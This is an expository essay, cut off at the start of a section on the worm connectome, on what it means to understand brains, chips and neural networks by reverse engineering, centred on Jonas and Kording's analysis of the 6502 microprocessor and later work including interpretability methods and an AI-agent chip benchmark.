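# Reverse engineering brains and neural networks: what it takes to understand a system from its components

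## What would count as understanding a computing system?

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished thing operates by studying it without its designer's plans. Engineers do this to their rivals' chips. Neuroscientists attempt something similar with brains, which never had a designer. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, have taken up the same task for neural networks, which are programs that acquire their inner workings by training on data rather than from a programmer. Chips, brains and neural networks are all computing systems because they take in signals, transform them, and produce other signals or behaviour. Researchers divide each system into components (transistors, nerve cells, the units of a network), trace how the components connect, and record what they do.

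How far reverse engineering can succeed depends on what counts as understanding a system. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have proposed different standards, and an explanation can meet one but not another.

### A radio in pieces

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik raised this problem in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, on which scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year. As they collected more facts, the whole seemed to make less sense. Lazebnik suspected that the method was at fault, so he followed his old mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

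His imaginary biologists know only that the box should play music. They obtain a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that seems equally important. Some radios need the metal object, while others that appear identical need the graphite one. A third researcher discovers that a switch determines which is needed. The two objects are aerials, and the switch selects the waveband. The biologists eventually have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

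Lazebnik thought that the biologists could now repair the radio in some cases. If a cylinder that is red in working radios is black in this one and smells of burnt paint, replacing it with a new red cylinder will probably work. But his radio also had tunable components, and when several of these drift out of tune, the fault doesn't show in their appearance or wiring. He thought the biologists had almost no chance of fixing this kind of fault. A trained repairman would fix it, and Lazebnik thought the difference lay in language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so any engineer reads it the same way. It gives the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance, and omits the colour. It also lets the reader recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device he has never seen before.

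Lazebnik himself pointed out a weakness in his parable, which is that his own radio stayed broken partly because its diagram had gone missing. A repairman has the factory's diagram and knows beforehand what a radio must do with the waves it receives, but a biologist studying a cell is given neither. The parable therefore shows fairly well that a list of parts is not enough, but it leaves open what an adequate description would have to contain when the investigator must write it from scratch.

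### Three levels, one adder

The most influential answer came from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels. The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

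A one-bit adder is small enough to show all three in full. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) includes the same circuit in its picture of a complete account of a chip. The adder takes two binary digits, A and B, and returns a sum digit S and a carry digit C.

| A | B | S (sum) | C (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
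| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This truth table is the "what", and the equation A + B = 2C + S summarizes it. The "why" has to come from outside the table. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, which is why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them. A chip needs an adder because adding long binary numbers column by column requires this step in every column, in a slightly larger version that also accepts the carry from the previous column.

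The table doesn't show how the circuit computes its outputs. In the textbook design, an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, produces the sum. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, produces the carry. But an engineer can get the same table using only NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Let N = NAND(A, B). Then C is the opposite of N, and S = NAND(NAND(A, N), NAND(B, N)). The two designs give the same outputs for every input, so we can't tell which one an adder uses from its inputs and outputs alone. Marr made the more general point that a computation usually has several possible representations, and each representation has several possible algorithms.

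A gate diagram in turn doesn't show what the gates are made of. In an older type of chip, a NAND gate is a pair of transistors in series between the output wire and ground, with a load that otherwise holds the output wire at a high voltage. Each transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on, so the output drops only when both transistors conduct. The electrical engineer can use this description to work out the gate's speed, the heat it gives off and what happens when a transistor burns out, which the gate diagram doesn't show. Other materials would also work. Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, the wooden building set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable procedure.

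Whether the circuit adds depends not only on its transistors but also on the convention that a high voltage stands for 1. If we reverse the convention, the same pair of transistors becomes a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. The adder as a whole then returns 1 for 0 + 0, so it no longer adds, even though every voltage is the same. Someone who measured the whole circuit perfectly but did not know how it encodes numbers would have no evidence that it was an adder.

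Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, Marr held that the computational level matters most. He compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone. The shape of the feathers makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. He also urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of nerve cells before knowing what the cells have to compute.

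The number of levels is not fixed at three. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier working paper, had four, with adders and memories on their own level between transistors and algorithms. *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012), by Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio, says that the scheme had played down the connections between levels, and that a serious theory of the brain should make predictions at several levels at once. Poggio also wanted to add learning and evolution at the top. His colleague Joel Leibo objected, in remarks printed with the paper, that he could not see how anyone would give a complete description of a system at the "level" of learning. Leibo seems right about the word "level", but Poggio's reason for the addition still holds. People who know how to make a machine learn a task can reproduce an ability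 without understanding the algorithm that the machine ends up with, as is the case with trained neural networks.

### Prediction, repair, control and brevity

Marr's levels sort explanations by subject but do not provide a way to check whether someone has an explanation. Four tests for this recur in the literature, each with its own practical appeal.

Prediction means stating what the system will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Repair is Lazebnik's test. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter, related test, in which understanding a brain region would mean describing its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so exactly that an artificial part could replace it. Control means being able to change the system's behaviour in a chosen way by acting on it. The remaining test, brevity, requires a description short enough for a person to follow.

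These often do not go together. A barometer predicts storms, but holding its needle still does not prevent them. Knowing that smoking causes lung cancer gives people a good deal of control over how many fall ill, without explaining how smoke changes a cell. Someone could repair the radio by replacing the burnt cylinder without knowing what the cylinder was for. The adder's truth table is brief and predicts the output for every possible input in four rows, but it is useless to a technician repairing a faulty adder. Philosophers call a description like the truth table a phenomenal model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains, such a model describes a mechanism's inputs, modifiers and outputs but omits the causal structure in between.

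A perfect simulation meets some criteria for understanding a system but not others. Suppose a program tracks the voltage on every wire of a processor, as the simulator behind Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment did. The program predicts the output for any input. It also helps with repair and control, because the user can delete a simulated transistor, or force one on, and watch the result. But it is as detailed as the chip itself, and a person who has it may have no idea what any region of the chip is for. Marr similarly complained that artificial intelligence researchers of his day presented a program for a task as if it were a theory of the task, when often the only way to find out whether the program would handle a given case was to run it.

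A short description of a system can cover cases that no one has simulated. A complete table for adding two 8-digit binary numbers has 65,536 rows, and one for two 64-digit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, more than any computer will ever print. "It adds" covers every row, and someone who knows this can judge a case that no one has run. Brevity is partly a matter of what readers need, and a hospital or a factory can do without it. It is also not enough by itself, since vague statements are short too. Lazebnik complained that his colleagues' verbal summaries were as loose as those of stock market analysts and avoided clear predictions. Whether a description can be both short and accurate depends on the system, and no amount of effort by the investigator can settle that in advance.

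### Mechanisms and their parts

Philosophers of science have tried to say what an explanation contains when it goes beyond inputs and outputs. Many of them now define a mechanism for a phenomenon as a set of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Transistors loose in a bag weigh as much as the same transistors on a chip, because weight is a simple sum over parts, but they can't add numbers unless they are organised into a circuit. The phenomenon also determines which parts count. A chip warms the air around it as well as adding numbers, and explaining the warmth would require different facts about the same silicon.

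An investigator needs a way to tell a working part from something that merely sits inside the system. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for this in 2007, called mutual manipulability. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, restates it as three conditions: the candidate must be a part of the whole, some change to the part's activity must change what the whole does, and some change to what the whole does must change the part's activity. In the paper's example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away from a touch on the head. Particular touch-sensitive neurons fire when the worm responds, and interfering with a neuron that belongs to the mechanism would alter the response.

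In the adder, the AND gate passes this test in both directions. Forcing its output to 1 makes the adder report a carry for 1 + 0, and switching the adder from computing 1 + 0 to computing 1 + 1 changes the gate's output from 0 to 1. The power supply passes in only one direction, because cutting it stops the addition but changing the numbers doesn't change the supply voltage. This matches the ordinary judgement that the adder needs electricity to add, but electricity is not part of how it adds.

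Critics found a flaw in the whole-to-part direction of mutual manipulability. The adder's adding is the activity of its gates, so nobody can change the adding first and then see whether that causes a change in a gate. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, reports the strong form of the objection, that the usual rules for a clean experimental intervention make mutual manipulability impossible. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call the criticism decisive. Craver and colleagues agree that nothing causes its own parts to act. Their revised account treats the phenomenon as a process from an input to an output, and a component as something on the causal path between them. This changes little for experimenters, who still alter the input and watch the part in one experiment, and alter the part and watch the output in another.

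Another limit of the test matters more in practice. Craver and colleagues offer the test as sufficient but not necessary, and they allow that a mechanism may contain built-in redundancy. If two gates can do the same job and one takes over whenever the other fails, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an investigator who removes parts one at a time will conclude that neither gate matters.

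Even a sound test for parts is of little use if every part depends strongly on every other. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described the kind of system that can usefully be taken apart. He called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each component are much stronger than interactions between components. An investigator can then study one component almost in isolation, summarise it by its inputs and outputs, and ignore its interior when studying the next. The adder within a processor is such a component. Only a handful of wires enter and leave it, and the circuits that use the sum work the same way whether XOR or NAND gates produced it.

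Simon also argued that complex things would tend to be like this. He imagined two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One builds each watch as a single whole, which falls to pieces when he puts it down. The other makes stable subassemblies and then joins them, so an interruption loses him only the piece he is working on. Suppose, for illustration, that a watch has 1,000 parts and each step carries a 1 per cent risk of interruption. The chance of finishing the undivided watch in one go is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, whereas a subassembly of ten parts succeeds about nine times in ten. Simon thought that evolution, by analogy, would more easily arrive at structures with separable parts. The argument makes near-decomposability likely, but not certain, for things that arise by assembling stable pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the components of a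 mechanism may be spread across a system, in which case researchers have to stop looking for one place per function.

### What a trained network consists of

An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a program repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to another.

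A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits a text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each, which every layer updates. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of ordinary units processes each token separately. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

A network can add bits as well, and with weights chosen by hand it needs only two units between input and output. Unit P computes A + B, and unit Q computes A + B − 1, with negative totals replaced by zero. The output layer then computes S = P − 2Q and C = Q.

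| A | B | P | Q | S = P − 2Q | C = Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network adds correctly for every row of the truth table, but its procedure differs from the textbook's. P counts the ones, Q detects an overflow, and the output layer subtracts. An investigator looking for the textbook's XOR gate in P or Q would not find it, because neither unit computes XOR.

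Researchers have two basic ways of intervening on a network. One is ablation, which silences a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in a brain a lesion. With Q set to zero, the network never outputs a carry, and its sum digit for 1 + 1 is 2. The other three rows do not change, so a researcher who left 1 + 1 out of the test would conclude that Q does nothing.

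Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on one input and stores a component's activation, then runs the network on a second input and replaces the component's activation with the stored one. If the output moves towards the result for the first input, the component held some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. For example, the researcher can store Q's activation from 1 + 1, which is 1, and insert it while the network computes 1 + 0. The carry changes from 0 to 1, as it should if Q represents the carry. Recording Q on many inputs and patching it on some of them provides the pair of experiments that Craver and colleagues ask for, applied to a network.

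The sum digit is harder to interpret. After the patch it is 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong for both inputs. The sum depends on P and Q together, and the patch has produced a combination, P = 1 with Q = 1, that no real input produces. The −1 therefore reflects the experiment at least as much as the network's normal working. This is easy to see with two units. In a large model, a researcher must first decide what to treat as a component, which may be a single unit or a direction in the joint activity of many, and has no table of correct values to show whether a patched state could occur without the patch.

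## What happened when neuroscience's methods were used on a microprocessor?

Researchers studying a brain or a large neural network cannot look up the right answer to check their findings. One way to test their methods is to use them on a machine that people designed and compare the findings with the design. The psychologist Brown (2014) imagined such a test in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a story about neuroscientists who come across an ordinary computer.

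Each of them studies it with a familiar technique. One fits the motherboard with an EEG cap, a set of electrodes that picks up brain waves through the scalp, and finds higher voltages around the disk controller whenever the disk is in use. Colleagues with a heat camera find that arithmetic warms the processor and file operations warm the disk. Later they decide that no part can be understood alone and start to chart which parts warm up together. By comparing 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they learn to diagnose the same fault in other machines. A neurophysiologist pushes a fine electrode into the processor, ten microns at a time, reaches a spot that is active for certain numbers, and announces that this area represents numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. The ones with faulty pictures all have damaged video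 cards, so she concludes that the picture depends on the video card.

Most of what the researchers in Brown's story find is true, and their diagnosis of broken disk controllers is useful, but none of them can explain how the computer runs a program. Brown concluded that neuroscience needed a shared theory of how the brain's elements combine into working units, much as engineers share circuit theory, and that collecting more results of the same kind would not produce one. A story can't establish this, because its author chooses the results. Jonas and Kording tested the idea by applying neuroscientists' usual analyses to a real chip design.

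### The chip and its textbook explanation

The microprocessor was the MOS 6502, an 8-bit chip from the 1970s. It and its close variants ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari VCS games console. A group of enthusiasts called Visual6502 had already mapped its wiring. They dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through light microscopes in 72 tiles, and traced the layers of metal and silicon partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them a netlist, which lists every transistor and the wires it joins. It contains 3,510 transistors, not counting 1,018 simpler ones that only hold wires at a high voltage by default.

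A simulator can use the netlist and a similar reconstruction of the console's graphics chip to work out the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds of game time each, and treated each game as a behaviour, as in an animal experiment. They also tried Asteroids, but it did not produce pictures reliably. The simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. It ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, far too slow for play, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so each game started up without anyone playing it.

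Computer science students learn a good explanation of how this chip works. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. One-byte stores called registers hold the numbers in use. An arithmetic logic unit adds or subtracts them, and the result goes back to a register or out to memory. This unit contains a byte-wide adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. A method would have succeeded if it had led an investigator some way towards discovering this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording used no numerical score and judged for themselves how close each result came to the textbook account.

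### Wiring and damage

Neuroscientists who have a wiring diagram often begin by sorting its cells into types. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip's transistors, running a clustering program on the wiring of the region that holds three of the registers. Each transistor in this chip has three terminals, a gate and two ends that the gate connects or disconnects. The program groups the transistors so that any two transistors' groups, and the distance between them, predict as well as possible whether the two connect and by which terminals.

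The groups that the analysis found had functions in the processor. One contained the clocked transistors, which keep a bit from one moment to the next. In two others, each transistor had one end connected to ground, and most of these transistors worked as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another group controlled when the registers read from and wrote to a shared set of wires. All the transistors in the netlist are physically of one type, although a neuroscientist would be inclined to call these groups cell types. The groups reflect both each transistor's immediate circuit and its place in the wider layout. Jonas and Kording considered the result superficially impressive but far from explaining how the processor works.

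That verdict is perhaps a little hard on the method, since storage, inversion and access to shared wires are the kinds of functions an explanation should include. But the program returned the clusters without names, and people who already knew the circuit named them. An investigator without that knowledge would have had to work out what each cluster did by other means.

Jonas and Kording also lesioned the simulated chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on. They then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

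| Result of forcing one transistor on | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. A researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that the 186 transistors that stopped only one game included a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. Jonas and Kording called this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that any program may use.

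A general-purpose part can look specific to one game. Suppose a transistor helps carry a digit from the third binary column to the fourth. If Donkey Kong's start-up includes an addition that depends on this carry and Pitfall's doesn't, disabling the transistor will stop Donkey Kong but let Pitfall start normally. The lesion result is correct for these games during start-up, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of what the transistor does.

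Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may well be ones that a game needs, because Jonas and Kording only tried forcing transistors on, not off. In a NAND gate made of two transistors in series, forcing one transistor on turns the gate into an inverter for the other input, while forcing it off keeps the output at 1 whatever the inputs are. A program may survive one of these faults but not the other. The test was also lenient, because a game that drew one frame and crashed on the second would count as unharmed.

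### Recordings from the transistors

For the other analyses, Jonas and Kording needed data that resembled recordings from neurons, which send brief electrical pulses called spikes. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, since that was the closest equivalent in the chip.

Jonas and Kording began with tuning curves. A neuroscientist might plot how often a cell in the visual system fires as a bar on a screen turns from vertical to horizontal, and conclude from a peak that the cell has something to do with lines at that angle. For the microprocessor, they plotted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some spiked most at a single brightness, and others had more complicated curves, like those physiologists also report.

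They displayed five of these transistors, none of which directly helped set a pixel's brightness. The most likely explanation is that a game goes through stages. If the screen is dark while the program sets up its variables and bright while it draws the scenery, every transistor active during the drawing stage will seem tuned to bright pixels. A neuron could be tuned for the same reason. It could also lie upstream or downstream of the cells that do the relevant calculation, and its tuning curve alone would not show which.

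Single cells may matter less than the patterns they form together. To look for these patterns, neuroscientists divide time into short intervals and record which cells fired in each one as a string of ones and zeros. Jonas and Kording did this for 64 transistors with typical firing rates, over the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs of transistors showed little or no correlation, yet a calculation that treated all 64 as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them would fire at once. Other scientists had found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong joint activity in real neurons, and had taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, the interactions are switches turning other switches on and off, and the statistics look much the same. So the combination may be a real property of a neural population without showing what sort of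 interaction produces it.

Brain scanners and electrodes placed outside cells measure the summed activity of many neighbouring cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these measurements by summing transistor switching in several regions of the chip, giving nearby transistors more weight, and smoothing the result over time. The averaged signals looked much like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and the relationship between power and frequency roughly followed a falling power law, with no single frequency dominating. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks because the chip runs on a clock.

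A 6502 is very unlikely to show self-organised criticality, a condition in which a system keeps itself poised between order and disorder, yet some neuroscientists take a power law in such signals as strong evidence of it. Jonas and Kording describe the rhythms as by-products of the computation that reveal little about the flow of information. The chip's activity does have region-specific rhythms, but they don't help an engineer explain how it executes an instruction.

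They applied Granger causality to the same regional signals to look for the direction of influence between regions. A signal X is said to Granger-cause a signal Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than Y's past alone. The regions came from five known parts of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero), the registers, and the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic.

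Several of the arrows matched real influences in the chip's circuits. Activity in the decoder predicted the status bits, and activity in the registers predicted the accumulator. Other results were wrong. In Donkey Kong, the analysis showed the two parts of the decoder communicating, although they work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers. An investigator who had only the arrows could not have told which were right. Even a perfect set of arrows between five regions would fall far short of explaining what any of the regions computes.

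Jonas and Kording applied the last method, dimensionality reduction, to all 3,510 transistors at once. It looks for a few underlying signals that together account for the activity of many components. They put the activity into a large table X, with one row per transistor and one column per moment, and searched for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to X. Table H holds the underlying signals, and W gives how much each signal contributes to each transistor's activity. They set the number of signals to six by hand because six gave the most interpretable picture, and then compared each one with 25 signals known to be important in the chip.

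Looking for shared activity worked better than any other method tried on the chip. Two of the six signals it found matched the two opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the line that switches between reading memory and writing to it. A neuroscientist who found a brain signal that followed something important in the same way would usually infer that it matters to how the brain works. But a clock and a read-write line affect much of what a processor does, so this method could be expected to find them. It did not identify the decoder, the registers or the adder as units. The matches also depended on a list of 25 known signals, which nobody can supply in advance for a brain.

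### What the chip can and can't stand in for

Jonas and Kording wanted the experiment to count against two beliefs. One is that neuroscience mainly lacks data. They had the state of every transistor at every moment, with no noise, so a shortage of measurements can't explain why the analyses fell short. Their gigabytes of data did lack variety, because they covered only three programs starting up. The other belief is that a tuning curve, a rhythm or a lesion effect shows what a part is for. The chip provides counterexamples, which don't need to resemble a brain very closely. If a transistor can be strongly tuned to brightness without having anything directly to do with it, strong tuning is not enough to establish a neuron's role.

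Predicting that the same methods will fail on brains requires the further assumption that they failed on the 6502 because of their own limitations, rather than because of something peculiar to that chip or to how they were used.

A processor doesn't contain its program. The same transistors run Donkey Kong and Pitfall, and the games differ because each has its own list of instructions in memory outside the chip. The chip's wiring therefore can't explain why one game has an ape and the other has a jungle. Jonas and Kording were asking how a processor computes, which the chip's wiring can explain. But their lesion study still classified transistors by game, so part of an adder looked like a Donkey Kong transistor. Brains probably have no such clean division between hardware and program. Much of what an animal has learned seems to lie in the connections between the same neurons that produce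 its behaviour, so studying its brain tissue may explain more about its behaviour than studying the chip can explain about a game.

The recordings also covered only the games starting up. They missed much of what the chip can do, and the authors accept that their six signals could not reflect it. They point out that a playable version would have added little, since the player's input is just a simple joystick and a few switches, and that research on movement relies heavily on tasks in which an animal only reaches for something. This is a fair description of movement research, but the recordings still captured a narrow range of the chip's behavior.

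A more damaging objection is that the experiments were poor. Suppose the chip only added 1 and 1 repeatedly, and then 1 and 0 repeatedly. The transistors that behaved differently in the two runs would lead an investigator towards the carry circuit, and lesioning a transistor during either run would show whether addition needed it. The authors agree that lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, but they reply that neuroscientists can't load code into an animal, and that even a simple task involves attention and several senses, among other things.

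Neuroscientists put a lot of effort into designing tasks that isolate one ability, as Jonas and Kording say, but the microprocessor's tasks were three whole video games, which don't isolate one. They describe the work as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods. They also didn't give the recordings to neuroscientists who had never heard of the 6502 and ask them to work out its design. The experiment therefore tested a set of standard analyses and left open the title's question of whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor.

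Critics have also said that the chip is the wrong test case. A reader's comment on Slashdot quotes the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux as saying that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. Neurons are noisy and come in hundreds of types, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Other neurons can take over after damage. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording list most of these differences and advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. They reply that the differences mostly make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic, has one type of component, and allows any experiment.

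The reply is right about access to the system but less convincing about the fit of the methods. An average over a region is informative if neighbouring components do similar work, which may be true of cells in parts of the brain, but neighbouring transistors in a gate often have quite different roles. A method could therefore work better on a complicated system that meets its assumptions than on a simple one that doesn't. The authors concede that tuning curves are arguably more justified in brains, because brain areas are more strongly modular, but they add that this modularity may be an illusion, since close study has found a great variety of responses within brain areas. They see little reason to expect any of the methods to work better on brains, but their experiment could not settle this because it tested the methods only on a microprocessor.

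Jonas and Kording also make narrower claims than some of their readers do. The Economist put a "faulty" toolkit on its cover, according to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017). A news report in Communications of the ACM concluded that science is far from duplicating the brain with electronics, which is a different question. The preprint *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the lesson to artificial intelligence, claiming that activation patching and other tools for interpreting neural networks repeat the mistake of mapping correlations onto a system. But activation patching changes a component and measures the effect on the output, so it is not correlational, and Jonas and Kording did not try anything like it on the chip. They also say explicitly that they do not consider connectomes useless, since they could not have simulated the chip without its netlist.

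These analyses, run on three games as they started up, did not recover a hierarchy that engineers already knew. This doesn't prove that every method that starts from the parts would fail.

### People who worked the chip out

People have worked out how the 6502 works starting from its silicon. Balázs Beregnyei drew a full schematic from a photograph of Rockwell's version of the chip, which used the original design. He also wrote notes on its circuits and presented them at a hacker conference in 2011, as NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Balazs' schematic and documents* records. The enthusiasts around Visual6502 studied the chip's behaviour in more detail. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists their studies of the memory that decodes instructions, the timing of data as it moves through the chip, and the instructions that programmers could run although the processor did not officially support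 them.

Unlike the clustering program, these people could draw on knowledge of how chips work in general. They knew that a processor would have registers and a decoder, and what an inverter looks like on silicon. Jonas and Kording also suggest that prior knowledge would help. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. An investigator who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs and outputs of one small region might find an adder there by experiment. They also hoped for experiments that separate one computation from the others, and for analyses that look explicitly for hierarchy or compare several processors.

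A neuroscientist can't draw expectations from a textbook on brain design in the same way. Jonas and Kording think that if the brain works simply, researchers may eventually guess the right model and confirm it by ruling out the alternatives, but that otherwise they may never guess it. In the meantime, they recommend testing methods on the chip, where a test takes little effort and failures are easy to see. HackSpace's *how is your brain like a microprocessor* also suggests that neurobiologists and hardware reverse engineers would gain from working together, and credits the methods with identifying the two-phase clock, among other findings.

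### Later attempts

*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) takes up the recommendation by proposing to test the tools of tinnitus research (the study of ringing in the ears) on systems that are fully known, even trivial ones.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes the missing standard of success. It defines reverse engineering as summarising a computation faithfully and concisely. Informally, the description must take up only a few bits and still be enough to choose a minimal intervention that changes the relation between inputs and outputs to a desired one. None of the results on the 6502 would meet this standard. The six underlying signals are a short summary, but they don't show which few transistors to alter so that the chip subtracts where it used to add. The full netlist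 would be enough to choose any change, but it is too long to meet the standard.

Kording himself returned to the chip to see whether a computer could learn to find causes better than the standard methods do. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, first established the right answers by experiment. In the simulator, they changed the state of one transistor, i, at a chosen moment and compared every other transistor, j, with its behaviour in an undisturbed run. The effect of i on j is the average difference over the next half clock cycle:

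effect of i on j = E[ | xⱼ with i changed − xⱼ undisturbed | ]

Here xⱼ is transistor j's sequence of states, and any effect above zero counts as a causal link. Links were rare. In the first stretch of the recording, about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had one.

These measurements also complicate the earlier lesion results, because a transistor's influence depends on when someone interferes with it. At one moment, changing transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip, apparently through the clock circuit. At an earlier moment in the same game, the same change affected only a few transistors. Transistor 134 had no effect on any other at the moment the researchers tested it, although wires connect it to its neighbours, so the wiring is not enough to tell which causal links are active. Forcing a transistor on for a whole game combines its effects from all these moments.

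Wang and Kording then trained a transformer to predict the links from recordings alone, using pairs from one half of the chip's transistors, and tested it on pairs from the other half. They scored each method by how well it ranked true links ahead of false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of pairs that have a link, which was below 0.01 in the first stretch of the recording.

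| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The transformer was trained only on Donkey Kong, so its scores on the other games are encouraging. They support Jonas and Kording's suspicion that the particular tools were part of the problem. But the transformer first needs many known causal links from the same kind of system, and in a brain, finding each link would take an experiment. Its output is also only a list of causally linked pairs. Even if the list were complete and correct, someone would still have to discover that certain transistors form an adder and others a decoder.

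By 2026, researchers were giving whole chips to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run their own programs over many steps. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on new chip designs rather than on the 6502. This makes sense because a language model has probably read a lot about the 6502 and might recall its organisation instead of finding it. In one task, the agent received a specification of a circuit's intended function and the circuit itself, which had 2,072 standard cells (small ready-made blocks such as gates), with the internal names removed and the order of the parts shuffled. The researchers had planted eight defects, and the agent had to write a test that would accept a correct circuit and expose each defect separately.

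Extracting a netlist from the layout's geometry took the Visual6502 group a lot of manual work, but it was not the hard part for an agent based on the model GPT-6.1-sol. The agent wrote its own software for this step and succeeded in two of four valid runs starting from the layout, compared with three of five starting from the netlist. In a separate case, an agent took less than ten minutes to turn the layout of a small accelerator chip into a model that matched the chip cycle for cycle.

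Zhou and colleagues did not accept an exact model as evidence of understanding, because a correct netlist is already an exact model and an agent can copy it. They therefore designed every task so that handing back the netlist would score zero. But this did not ensure that agents studied the circuit. With one wording of the defect task, the GPT-6.1-sol agent spent 33 per cent of its actions analysing the netlist and passed six of nine valid runs. A later wording called the circuit a black box and asked for a reference model. The agent then built its own model from the specification and compared the circuit's outputs with it. It spent only 2 per cent of its actions analysing the netlist and passed three of five runs. With so few runs, a modest difference in success could have gone unnoticed, but the agent could still find every planted defect while hardly looking at how the circuit worked.

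## What has a wiring diagram explained about brains, and what had to be added?

Jonas and Kording could simulate the 6502 from its netlist because all its transistors follow the same known rule. A brain's nearest equivalent to a netlist is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut nervous tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. They also mark the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron passes signals to another. The map doesn't include a rule for what each neuron does with its inputs, and neurons vary much more than the transistors on a chip.

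### The worm's wiring and its signals

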